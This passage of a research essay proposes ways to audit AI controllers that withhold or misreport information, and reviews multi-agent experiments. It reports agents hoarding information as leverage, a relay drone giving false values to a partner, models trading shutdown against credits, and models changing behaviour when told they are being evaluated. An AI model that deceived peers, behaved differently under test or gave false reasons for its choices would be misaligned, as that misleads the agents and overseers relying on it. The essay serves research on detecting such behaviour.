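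Even results from the right models may not hold when those models interact with others. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that did better with full disclosure in auctions against copies of itself. When Erdogan and colleagues paired it with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or Grok 4.3, full disclosure lowered total gains in every pairing. Agents also lose less when a controller withholds information if they have more chances to ask each other questions. When the limit rose from two messages to twelve, copies of GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 points if they knew only their own values, compared with 2.8 points under full disclosure.

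The effect can also depend on whether the news is good or bad. In a simulated resource conflict described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), researchers told the agents how much of a shared resource remained. When it was plentiful, the agents used it less carefully, and the share of the environment that survived fell from 73 to 57 percent. When it was scarce, the number of attacks fell from 284 to 223. A controller in such a system might have reason to share bad news and withhold good news, although the final outcomes did not change and each condition had only five runs.

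An auditor therefore has to measure *W* with the agents the controller will govern, in the same combination and with the same prompts and opportunities to talk. The effect should also be large. If the auditor used Claude Sonnet 5's auctions, where withholding gained only 1.6 points, the true effect might have the opposite sign, and a controller that served the group would then seem to work against it. Erdogan and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals cover variation between markets but not between repeated answers to the same prompt, so an auditor would also need to repeat the runs.

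### When a wrong forecast looks like indifference

Even with an accurate benchmark, the auditor can misread a controller that wants to help but misjudges how. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how false beliefs can obscure a person's preferences. In one example, a person takes a long route and eats at a vegetarian café. She may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the related point that an agent can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

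The choice model shows what happens to the audit. A controller can respond only to its forecast of *W*. Suppose the forecast equals *m* + *kW*, where *k* measures how well it tracks the truth. A perfect forecast has *m* = 0 and *k* = 1. With a flat payment, the log-odds of withholding become

*b*(*m* + *kW*) + *r* = (*bk*)*W* + (*bm* + *r*).

The auditor's estimate of concern for the group is therefore *bk* instead of *b*. If the controller forecasts that exact values always help traders by 16.6 points, then *k* = 0 and *m* = −1.66. A welfare-serving controller with *b* = 1 would then withhold 16 percent of the time whether there were two goods or ten, and would look like a fixed rule that usually discloses. If its forecasts had the wrong sign, *k* would be negative and the controller would appear to be working against the group.

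A language model could make such mistakes because it has probably read far more about groups of people than about groups of language models, and the two can react differently. Ilami and Heydari note that research on human cooperation suggests that tight clusters should protect cooperators, but the clustered arrangement was the worst in all three games where individual and group interests conflicted.

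One remedy is for an auditor to ask the controller how much each disclosure option would earn the agents. Hu and colleagues used a similar method, having each agent predict the others' average contribution before choosing its own. They could then split each contribution into the others' actual average, the error in the prediction, and the difference between the agent's contribution and its prediction. For the controller, comparing its forecasts with the measured values gives *k*, and comparing its choices with its forecasts gives *b*. But a self-interested controller might forecast whatever would justify the choice it already preferred, so the auditor can't rely on the stated forecast alone.

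The auditor should also run the test with the measured *W* written into the prompt, since this may change the result. In experiments with GPT-5.4 reported in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), correct beliefs supplied at the moment of decision guided the model's choices more reliably than the beliefs it reported itself. According to the paper, a simple rule could use a supplied belief, so a good response doesn't necessarily show that the model understands the other player.

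If the controller ignores *W* when it has to forecast the effects itself but follows *W* when the prompt includes it, poor forecasting is the more likely explanation, and its developers could improve its disclosures by giving it measurements from the agents it governs. Better measurements won't help if it ignores *W* in both versions. A controller that passes only when the prompt includes *W* may still do harm in deployment, where nobody has measured *W* and it has to rely on its own forecast.

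## AI agents whose pay for sharing, withholding or managing was changed

Four experiments from 2026 come close to running the own-stake test on language models. One paid agents for sharing, one let a single agent profit from what it told another, one changed a manager's pay, and one told traders to think further ahead. The main question for each is whether it changed an agent's own payoff while keeping the harm to others fixed.

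### Sharing that costs the sender nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten agents in an imaginary company where each needed information that others held. The company had 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's sales, and each agent started with its own set. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. A public directory showed which agents held each piece.

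Yadav and colleagues told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. Sending a piece earned nothing and cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. In the audit's terms, an agent's own gain from withholding (*P*) was therefore zero, and the other agents' gain (*W*) was negative.

A simple program that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits immediately needs two rounds per task. Each of an agent's two tasks is then worth about $5,000 a round, so an agent that holds back the last missing piece for one round costs its colleague about $5,000. Ten copies of this program completed 204 tasks in a run, and Yadav and colleagues used that total as the ceiling.

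The researchers ran each of eight models five times, with the same model behind all ten agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many tasks as the program. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent as many, fewer than the weaker o3-mini, at 50 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the method for explaining a low score applies to any model.

### Unwilling or unable

An agent group can score badly because its members withhold information, or because they forget to request what they need or fail to submit finished work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system requested each missing piece of information from every agent listed as holding it, and the agents decided whether to answer. With automatic answers, the agents decided what to request, and the system truthfully supplied it. A group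 that does well with automatic answers but badly with automatic requests seems able to do the work but unwilling to share.

The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
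| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was poor at requesting it. An auditor could use the same method on a controller that seems to withhold information. If the controller still fails to pass on a piece of information after another program has identified who needs it, poor planning is a less likely explanation.

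The diagnosis is weaker for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini than it appears from the table. Automatic requests should help a group or make no difference, yet both models completed far fewer tasks with them. GPT-5-mini answered 65 percent of requests, up from 45 percent, but finished half as many tasks. The agents evidently still had to submit their own work, because o3-mini submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it held every piece, down from 95 percent. Withholding alone cannot explain these results, and the many automatic requests may have distracted the agents or crowded their prompts.

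The agents' private notes support the same conclusion. Each agent recorded its reasoning every round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39 percent of o3's notes, 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1 percent of o3-mini's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

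Even o3 may have misjudged its own interests. In another note, an o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept the piece after sending it. The published example of a full prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information and does not state that the sender keeps a copy, though an agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its list. An agent that expected to lose a piece by sending it would think it gained from withholding, even though the experimenters had set no such gain. Asking the agents to calculate their own payoffs would show whether they made this mistake.

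### A bonus for each piece shared

Yadav and colleagues then paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it shared truthfully. The recipient's task was still worth $10,000, so the bonus changed the sender's stake but not the direct harm of withholding. For comparison, they replaced the bonus in other runs with a written protocol that told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit at once. None of the other three experiments changed the payoff for disclosing information.

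| Model | Requests answered: no bonus | Requests answered: bonus | Tasks: no bonus | Tasks: bonus | Tasks: protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 60% | 69% | 34 | 100 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 60% | 79 | 137 | 157 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 94 | 137 | 166 |
| o3-mini | 95% | 104% | 103 | 123 | 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 75% | 132 | 126 | 140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 126% | 161 | 163 | 165 |

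Figures above 100 percent mean that agents also sent pieces nobody had requested. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, an increase much too large to be due to chance. It had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared almost everything.

Increased sharing explains only part of o3's improvement. Its rate of answering requests rose by 8.5 points, less than the uncertainty of about ±10.6 points in the original rate. The share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45 to 77 percent, though the bonus did not reward submitting. An auditor who looked only at the group's output would overestimate how strongly pay affected disclosure.

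For every model in the experiment except o3, the protocol helped more than the bonus did, so the bonus may have worked partly as an instruction to share. An instruction would lower *r*, the general tendency to withhold, without showing that the agents respond to pay. The auditor could test this by also paying agents to withhold. An agent that responds to the money should then share less, while one that responds to the mention of sharing might not.

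The bonus also went to all ten agents, so each agent's own pay and its expectations about the others changed together. If an o3 agent held pieces back to trade them, it had less reason to do so once it knew that everyone else earned money by sharing. An auditor could separate the two effects by paying the bonus to only one agent and having simple programs play the other nine.

Yadav and colleagues also hid the other agents' revenues, to test whether agents withheld information to come out ahead. GPT-5-mini completed 49 percent more tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer. This change also removed the public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so it cannot show whether rivalry was the cause.

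### A relay that can profit from a false report

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe 15 ways in which groups of agents can fail, including one they call strategic information withholding or misreporting. Their definition starts from a truthful report *T*(*o*), which preserves everything relevant in what the agent has observed, *o*. The information that a message *m* reveals about the world is σ(*m*). An agent withholds if

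σ(*m*) ⊊ σ(*T*(*o*)),

meaning that its message reveals only part of what the truthful report would. It reports falsely if it may send a message that truthful reporting would never produce. Either act is strategic if it raises the agent's expected utility and lowers the system's utility or leaves it unchanged. This is broader than manipulative restriction, because it includes false statements and cases where the system loses nothing.

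In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a coordinator chose target cells on a map each round, with hidden values of −1, 0, 1 or 2. It sent these cells to Agent 1, a drone that could see the whole map. A second drone, Agent 2, knew only what Agent 1 told it. Agent 2 picked a cell first, and Agent 1 then picked from the rest. Each drone scored the value of its cell. The researchers told both drones to maximise the team's total first and their own score second.

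In the first round of a published example, the four cells were worth −1, 0, 1 and 2. Agent 1 reported the cell worth 2 as 0 and the cell worth 1 as 2. Agent 2 took the cell worth 1, which left the cell worth 2 for Agent 1. With a true report, Agent 2 would presumably have scored 2 and Agent 1 would have scored 1, so the team's total would have been 3 either way.

Huang and colleagues interpret the false reports as a trade-off between personal gain and collective performance. In this round, however, the lie did not hurt the team, and it served both of Agent 1's assigned goals in their order of priority. The audit would still record a loss because it counts only Agent 2's score, even though a drone that followed its instructions perfectly could have told the same lie.

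Agent 1 reported 128 values across eight runs of four rounds, and 72 of them (56 percent) were false. The rate ranged from 37.5 to 75 percent between runs. The most common errors were reporting a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2, which suggests that the false reports had a purpose, because random mistakes would have been more varied.

Huang and colleagues counted only reported values that differed from the true ones, so these rates do not measure how often Agent 1 chose to deceive. If it swapped the two best values in every round, it would deceive Agent 2 every time, but only half of its reported values would be false. If it only marked down the best cell, a quarter would be false. The rates also leave out omissions, although the name of the risk includes withholding.

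The relay is the closest of the four experiments to an AI controller, because one agent decides what another can know. But Huang and colleagues never changed the drones' incentives, so the experiment lacks a comparison that could link the false reports to Agent 1's stake. Two small changes would supply it:

- **Own-stake test:** Agent 1 receives a fixed score each round, whichever cell it gets. Its gain from the lie falls from 1 to 0, while Agent 2 still loses 1. Any false reports that remain would come from errors or habit.
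- **Welfare test:** Agent 2 scores double for any cell. Agent 1 still gains 1 by lying, but Agent 2 now loses 2 and the team's total falls from 5 to 4. A drone that puts the team first should stop lying, while one that follows only its own score should continue.

In another of the 15 experiments, Huang and colleagues did change what an agent paid to favour a partner. Three agents shared one processor, and an agent that finished a stage of its job could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to advance each other until both had finished, which left the third unable to afford its job. When it cost $80, the alliance broke up sooner and fewer runs ended with an agent shut out. There were few trials, and the favour was a place in a queue, not information. Still, the design shows that an auditor can charge for such a choice without changing its effect on the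 agent left behind.

### Pay for holding the post

In many organisations, whoever controls information also holds a post with other benefits. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies such a post in a public-goods game. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round, and each token an agent contributed returned 0.32 tokens to that agent. One agent, the manager, saw each agent's contribution, while the workers saw only the total. The manager could also spend tokens to punish or reward individuals. The agents elected a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages.

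Seyedin and colleagues gave the manager 5 extra tokens per round, gave nothing extra, or charged 3 tokens. They tested six models, with the same model in every role, and counted private deals, in which an agent offers something in exchange for a vote. With a salary, Qwen's deals rose from 12.0 to 26.0 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Claude's from 20.0 to 23.8. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made no deals without a salary, but made 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 with one. GPT-4o made none in either condition. They report that deals became less common when the manager was charged, but give no rates for that condition.

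Some of these changes are small. If each condition had five trials of 20 rounds, Grok's rate amounts to seven messages, and Claude's rise is from 100 to 119. Seyedin and colleagues don't report how much results varied between trials, and they warn readers not to rely on small differences. Qwen's increase, from about 60 deals to 130, is harder to dismiss.

The salary changed an agent's own payoff, but not its payoff from withholding anything. A sitting manager earns 5 tokens a round whether it is open or secretive, so the salary cancels out of the comparison. It can affect disclosure only through the next election. If keeping workers in the dark raised a manager's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, the salary would add

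0.10 × 5 rounds × 5 tokens = 2.5 tokens

to its gain from withholding. With the charge of 3 tokens a round, the same advantage at the polls would cost it 1.5 tokens.

Paying the manager also gives every agent more reason to seek the post, including agents with no power over information. This competition for votes led to the deals. An auditor who saw a manager become more secretive after a pay rise could not tell whether it was protecting its income, repaying supporters or facing more determined rivals. The rise would also change what the other agents say and do, and so change the consequences of any disclosure.

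The auditor can remove the competition by appointing a permanent manager and paying it for particular disclosures. Seyedin and colleagues appointed permanent managers in other runs, but did not vary their pay. The auditor would also have to let the manager choose whether to disclose information. In this game, the rules hid individual contributions from the workers, and the manager could not publish them. It could have mentioned them in a message, but Seyedin and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

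A private deal is also a poor proxy for manipulative restriction. In one message classified as a deal, Claude asked for the recipient's vote and promised to reward cooperative agents if elected, which might have been good for the group. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that such a deal is hard to classify as either corruption or ordinary leadership. Both sides kept their word in only 18 percent of the deals the researchers could trace.

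Their figures for group welfare show why the audit excludes the controller's own pay. Over 20 rounds, groups with a Claude manager gained 1,436 tokens when the manager received a salary and 1,374 when it was charged. The payoff formula suggests that these totals include the manager's pay, meaning the salary added 100 tokens and the charge removed 60. If so, excluding that pay leaves 1,336 tokens with the salary and 1,434 with the charge, so the groups did better when the manager was charged.

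### A prompt to think ahead

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, studied traders who could profit from withholding information. Three AI agents bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, and each trader privately knew one or two of them. The traders took turns for three, six or nine rounds. They always wrote notes that only they could read later, and in half of the market designs they could also post public comments.

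Galanis told some traders to maximise their payoff in the current round only, and others to maximise the sum over all their rounds and consider how a trade would affect what others believe. A trader with the longer horizon has more reason to stay quiet. Suppose it alone knows that the answer is yes, and a bet that pays £1 for yes is priced at 50p. It can earn about £69 by buying until the price is close to £1. If it posts the news first and another trader buys before its next turn, the other trader gets the £69.

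The first wave covered 1,772 markets and eight models, from the small open model gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Galanis measured withholding by comparing the length and content of each trader's private notes and public comments, and had a language model judge how much the comments revealed about the trader's secret. Prompting agents to think ahead had no effect on these measures. Agents seemed to withhold information with or without the prompt, and in 99 percent of markets their public comments were shorter on average than their private notes.

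Galanis prefers to explain this by the agents' inability to plan over several rounds, rather than by indifference to their own payoff. He points out that their comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where only round 9 was the last. Traders also did not become more open on their own last turn, such as round 4 for the first trader in a six-round market. An agent that responded to its stake would have done so, because sharing could no longer reduce its payoff.

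The design also limited how much the prompt could affect the results. In a three-round market, each trader acts only once, so it has no later rounds to consider and both prompts have the same meaning. The same is true of every trader's last turn in a longer market. Across the three lengths, the prompts differ in meaning on only 9 of 18 turns. If the longer horizon had raised withholding by 10 points on those turns, the average over all turns would have risen by only 5.

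The measure of withholding is also imprecise. An agent has to explain its trade in a private note, but it can reveal its whole secret in one short sentence. A brief comment may be completely open, so the 99 percent figure does not show that agents nearly always withheld information. The measures can still register a change. When Galanis told a later wave of agents which factors had affected prices and profits in the first wave, their comments became more deceptive and shorter relative to their notes. This makes it less likely that the agents were already as secretive as they could be.

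Showing that the prompt's effect is small would require an equivalence test. The same twelve teams of traders played all the markets, so the number of markets can make the results look more precise than they are. Galanis accounts for this in his main analysis and also calculates the smallest effect the design could have detected for each treatment.

Theory also predicts some of the null results. If every trader is rational, prices in these markets should come to reflect all the private information, whether or not traders think ahead. The prompt did not change the accuracy of prices, which could mean that the traders ignored it or that they were perfectly rational. The messages are more informative than the prices, because a trader that thinks ahead could still delay its disclosures.

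The main limitation for an own-stake test is that Galanis changed which payoffs he told the agents to pursue, but never changed the payoff rule itself. A similar audit of a controller would first have to show that the controller understood the longer horizon, for example by asking it how much payoff it would lose in later rounds if it disclosed now. Without that check, a null result could reflect concern for the group, indifference to pay or a failure to plan.

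### Which payoffs moved

The four experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | What changed | Own payoff from disclosure | Consequences for the others | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | $1,000 for each piece shared | Changed | Direct harm fixed, but all agents got the bonus | Requests answered, tasks completed |
| Huang and colleagues (relay) | Nothing | Fixed | Fixed | False values reported |
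| Seyedin and colleagues | Manager's pay | Changed only through re-election | Not fixed, because competition for the post changed | Private deals |
| Galanis | The horizon in the instructions | Fixed | Fixed | Comments compared with private notes |

Only the sharing bonus comes close to the own-stake test, and none of the four experiments includes a welfare test, which limits what even the bonus can show. Under the choice model, the log-odds that an agent withholds a piece are *aP* + *bW* + *r*. In thousands of dollars, *P* was 0 without the bonus and −1 with it, and *W* was about −5 throughout. If unanswered requests are a fair measure of withholding, o3 withheld 40 percent of the time without the bonus and 31 percent with it. The log-odds fall from −0.41 to −0.78, so *a* is about 0.37, but the rates are uncertain enough that it could be close to zero.

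The experiment cannot be used to estimate *b*, because *W* never varied. Without the bonus, the log-odds of −0.41 equal −5*b* + *r*. If o3 had no general tendency to share or withhold, *b* would be 0.08 and the exchange rate *a*/*b* would be about 4.5. But if o3 had a slight habit of answering requests, with *r* at −0.41, *b* could be zero, and the same figures would fit an agent with no concern for its colleagues. A larger bonus, or a payment for withholding, would improve the estimate of *a* but would not separate *b* from *r*.

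An auditor could tell the two agents apart by changing the value of the recipient's task. If some tasks were worth $40,000 instead of $10,000, withholding a needed piece for a round would cost the recipient about $20,000, while the sender's payoff would stay at zero. The agent with *b* = 0.08 would then withhold only 16 percent of the time, and the agent with a habit of answering would still withhold 40 percent of the time. About 50 requests at each value would be enough to detect the difference, if each came from a separate run.

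## Separating concern for others from indirect self-interest in AI agents

Even when a welfare test keeps the controller's stated payoff fixed, the controller may protect the group because it expects something in return, such as reciprocity from the agents it helps, a reputation that will win it cooperation later, or a good score on what it believes is a test. The auditor's stated payoffs include none of these benefits.

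Suppose the controller expects to get back ρ units for every unit it gains for the group, and to lose ρ units for every unit it costs them. Its own expected gain from withholding is then *P* + *ρW*, and the log-odds of withholding become

*a*(*P* + *ρW*) + *bW* + *r* = *aP* + (*b* + *aρ*)*W* + *r*.

The welfare test therefore measures *b* + *aρ* instead of *b*. A purely self-interested controller with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *ρ* = 0.5 behaves the same in this test as one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 that expects no return. At *P* = +2 and *W* = −2, both withhold in 73 percent of runs. If the auditor removes any prospect of a return, the self-interested controller withholds in 88 percent of runs, while the other stays at 73 percent.

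*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) presents experiments designed for this problem. In them, each of three recent models divided credits and tasks between itself and another model. The study did not test decisions about disclosing information, so the controller versions described below are adaptations.

### Four ways to isolate a motive

Perrault and Wilder draw a causal graph in which a model's actions depend on its total utility, made up of self-regarding and other-regarding utility. Self-regarding utility comes from direct benefits, such as credits for the model, and from instrumental benefits, such as future favours or another agent's help with a shared goal. Other-regarding utility is the value the model places on another agent's success as an end in itself. The model's beliefs about the other agent, including how similar the two are, can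 affect both the instrumental benefits and the other-regarding utility.

A model that gives up credits so that another can have more may care about the other's success or may expect something in return. The choice looks the same either way, so changing the payoffs alone cannot show which motive it has. Perrault and Wilder propose four strategies, each of which relies on an assumption to rule out one of the explanations.

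The most direct strategy changes whether cooperation can bring a return, for instance by making a model's choices visible to agents it will meet later. It assumes that this affects behaviour only through the expected return. In the example of agents A and B, the auditor would tell the controller either that the agents will eventually learn what it withheld or that they never will. The agents must learn this only after they have acted, because learning it earlier would also change *W*. If the controller discloses more when told that they will find out, it probably expects repayment or cares about its reputation. The assumption fails if the controller discloses more to spare the agents the distress of learning that it withheld information, because that is a form of concern for them.

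A researcher can also offer the other agent something it values but cannot easily use to repay the model. Perrault and Wilder use assignments of a preferred kind of task, which they assume have little instrumental value. A model that gives up its own preferred tasks for another agent it will not meet again is then more likely to be acting out of concern. For a controller, the withheld news might be which of two equally paid jobs A would like better. A would benefit from knowing this but would have no extra money to share.

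The third strategy describes the other agent in two ways that differ only in how close it seems to the model. It assumes that the model can expect the same return under both descriptions, so a change in behaviour must come from a difference in concern. If behaviour stays the same, the result is inconclusive, because the model may care about both agents equally or about neither. An auditor could tell the controller in some runs that the restricted agents are copies of it and in others that they are unrelated, while keeping the description of their abilities, goals and future dealings with it the same in every run.

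The last strategy varies how useful the other agents are to the controller across runs. The auditor might tell the controller that A and B will spend their earnings on a goal it shares, or on something it has no use for. If the controller discloses equally often in both cases, it probably isn't disclosing because it expects a return. This assumes that the controller doesn't care less about the more useful agents by just enough to cancel the effect of an expected return. If disclosure does change, either concern for the agents or self-interest could be responsible. The absence of a change is the informative result, so the auditor needs an equivalence test, which requires a much larger sample.

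Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several strategies, because any one assumption may be wrong.

### Credits, upkeep and shutdown

In Perrault and Wilder's simulated environment, each model instance has a balance of credits and pays 10 per round for computing power. If its balance falls below zero, the platform shuts it down permanently. Credits are worth about $1 each, and instances can also spend them on their own goals. In each choice, the model picks one of two packages, each specifying assignments and pay for itself and another model. They found that the models consistently preferred more credits when nothing else differed, a preference that any test that gives a model its own stake needs to confirm.

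Three of the choices involved credits. Each pair of numbers gives the model's own credits first, then the other model's.

| Choice | Starting balances | One package pays | The alternative pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit exchange | 100, 100 | 0, 40 | 40β, 0 |
| Own shutdown | 9, 20 | 0, 10,000 | 1, 0 |
| Other model's shutdown | 20, 9 | 100, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the first row, Perrault and Wilder adjusted β until the model chose each package half the time. At that point, β is the number of credits the model will give up for each credit the other party receives, so it corresponds to *b*/*a*, the inverse of the audit's exchange rate. In the second row, the model has 9 credits and owes 10, so it survives only if it takes the package that pays it 1 credit.

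The fourth choice fixed everyone's pay at 10 credits and varied the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 could each give up one or two tasks of a kind they preferred so that the other model received two or four more of that kind. Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a varied mix, so it could give up variety to benefit the other model. The published prompt doesn't state which tasks the other model likes, so a model that refused may have doubted that the other shared its taste. An auditor should therefore tell the controller what the restricted agents value.

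The other model was one of seven kinds:

- the model's own "continuation";
- a "fork" of the model;
- the same model with a different history;
- a different model with a different history;
- a different model with similar goals;
- a different model with similar capabilities;
- a model of an unknown family that had mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

The continuation and the fork had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context as the model making the choice. Their descriptions differed only in the term used for their relationship to that model.

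Perrault and Wilder tested these choices in three settings. In the baseline, the other model would never learn of the decision. In the public setting, future models would be able to see it. In the repeated-evaluation setting, the prompt began by announcing a simulated evaluation used in training, and defined each model's reward as the credits it accumulated, averaged over many episodes.

### What the three models did

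In the baseline, Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own (β = 1) if that model was its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals. It valued other models' credits less. Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Because a continuation and a fork offer the same prospect of a return, Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol has some concern for other models that depends on how close they seem to it.

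Sol may instead have regarded its continuation as itself. Giving that continuation 10,000 credits would then resemble saving money for later, and would not be evidence that Sol cares about other agents. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that the boundary between self and other is unclear for AI agents. An orchestrator whose subagents run on the same model as it does might share information freely with them and still withhold it from everyone else. An auditor should therefore test the orchestrator both with subagents that run on its own model and with subagents that run on a different one.

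Making choices public raised Sol's exchange rate and led it to give up more preferred tasks. In the choice model, the exchange rate β is *b*/*a* when the choice is private and *b*/*a* + *ρ* when the other agent can repay it, so the rise estimates *ρ*, the expected return. Publicity did not make Sol more willing to accept its own shutdown or less willing to let the other model shut down.

GLM behaved similarly. It gave more credits and preferred tasks to unfamiliar models when its choices were public, which suggests an interest in reputation. But it also put some value on keeping any other model running, at about the same rate in private as in public. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as a basic level of concern combined with strategic reasoning.

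Fable valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown to keep others running, and gave up variety in its tasks. It was less protective of the model that played video games. Making Fable's choices public changed them little, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that expected returns explain little of its cooperation. One of the estimates behind this comparison is very uncertain, because Fable refused to answer in 43 of the 48 runs where its choices were public and its own shutdown would benefit its continuation.

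Another possible explanation is that Fable cooperated to satisfy a human evaluator. If so, publicity would not have changed its behavior either, because the public setting changed only what future models would see, and the experimenters could read Fable's answers in every setting. A controller could likewise ignore what the restricted agents will find out and still act to win its developers' approval.

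Announcing repeated evaluation made Sol and GLM much less cooperative. Sol still gave some weight to credits for its continuation and for a model with similar goals, and it still gave up preferred tasks for its continuation. Perrault and Wilder wanted to see whether copies would cooperate because each could predict the others' choices. Such cooperation could raise their average reward. They found no sign of it in Sol or GLM, which mostly pursued their own immediate credits. Fable came closer, because it began to value credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models.

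This setting revealed that the situation was a test, defined success as earning credits, and described many repetitions, all at the same time. Sol may have become less generous because it learned what the evaluators were scoring, and its earlier generosity may have been a guess about what they wanted. An auditor could separate these explanations by announcing a test with no scoring rule in some runs, a score based on the controller's own points in others, and a score based on group welfare in the rest.

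Perrault and Wilder caution that different framing can dramatically change how current models behave, so the results may not hold in other settings. They present the study mainly as a method for examining future models, which they expect to have more stable dispositions.

### Labels and the cost of helping

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) also varied what they told a model about another agent's identity, and separately increased how much the model had to sacrifice to help. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They measured behaviour that looks like welfare regard, but say they have no strong evidence of what causes that behaviour.

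In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and another agent bought supplies from separate budgets. Opus could give up an item on its own list so that the other agent could complete its purchases. It did so in 55 percent of the sessions in which the prompt identified the other agent as Opus 4.8, and in 21 percent of those in which the prompt identified it as GPT-5.5. These rates did not differ significantly with the model that actually played the other agent.

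This resembles Perrault and Wilder's comparison of a continuation with a fork, but changing an agent's name may also change the return the controller expects. In some sessions of a follow-up run, Opus reasoned that a copy of itself was not a competitor and that it could trust the copy's request. The label therefore affected what Opus expected to happen, and perhaps also its concern for the other agent. An auditor who relabels restricted agents should state how trustworthy they are and whether they compete with the controller, so that the label carries less information.

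In the cost experiment, Opus 4.8 monitored conversations between agents. In each conversation, an orchestrator insulted a subagent that was doing competent work. Opus could let the conversation continue or step in, but stepping in would leave a stated number of other conversations unreviewed.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Opus stepped in |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
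| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

These rates, and their decline, come from only three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, Opus stepped in at least 80 percent of the time at every cost. When asked afterwards what constraints it had worked under, Opus always named the cost.

The experiment is not an own-stake test, because Opus itself lost nothing by stepping in. The loss fell on other conversations, which might also have contained agents in need of protection, and on the monitoring job Opus had been given. An agent that cared equally about everyone might well leave one subagent to its insults in order to review 200 other conversations. Cassel and colleagues consider the decline reasonable for this reason. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much weight a model gives its own payoff relative to another's.

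Between 3 and 10 unreviewed conversations, the log-odds of stepping in fell by about 0.23 for each additional conversation, but between 100 and 200 they fell by less than 0.01. The audit's choice model assumes that each extra unit has the same effect. That assumption clearly fails here, though pooling three conversations with different switching points could explain part of the curve. An exchange rate measured at small stakes could therefore be badly wrong at large ones, so an auditor should test several sizes of *P* and *W*.

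### Reasons the models did not write down

Perrault and Wilder checked how much reading a controller's reasoning would have revealed, since that would be simpler than running all these conditions. When publicity made a model more cooperative, they measured how much of the increase occurred in responses that gave reputation or reciprocity as a reason. They made a similar comparison for the model that played video games. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the responses, and the researchers agreed with it in 90 percent of the 50 cases they reviewed.

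For GLM, whose full reasoning was available, most of the changes occurred in responses that stated the relevant motive. However, GLM treated the video-game player differently when it assigned tasks, and its reasoning did not clearly attribute this to the games. Sol's reasoning barely mentioned the motives for several of its changes, and Fable's also omitted some. The developers of Sol and Fable release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the missing motives may have appeared in the full text.

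The reason a model gives for its choice may also be wrong. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, test explanations by editing one feature of a prompt and sampling many new responses. In one case, the small model Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its reasoning was that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, which suggests that the show's position mattered far more than its fame.

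An auditor can check a controller's excuses in the same way. If an orchestrator says it kept a draft from a subagent because the draft was too long, the auditor can replace the draft with a two-line version with the same findings. If the orchestrator still withholds it, length was not the main reason.

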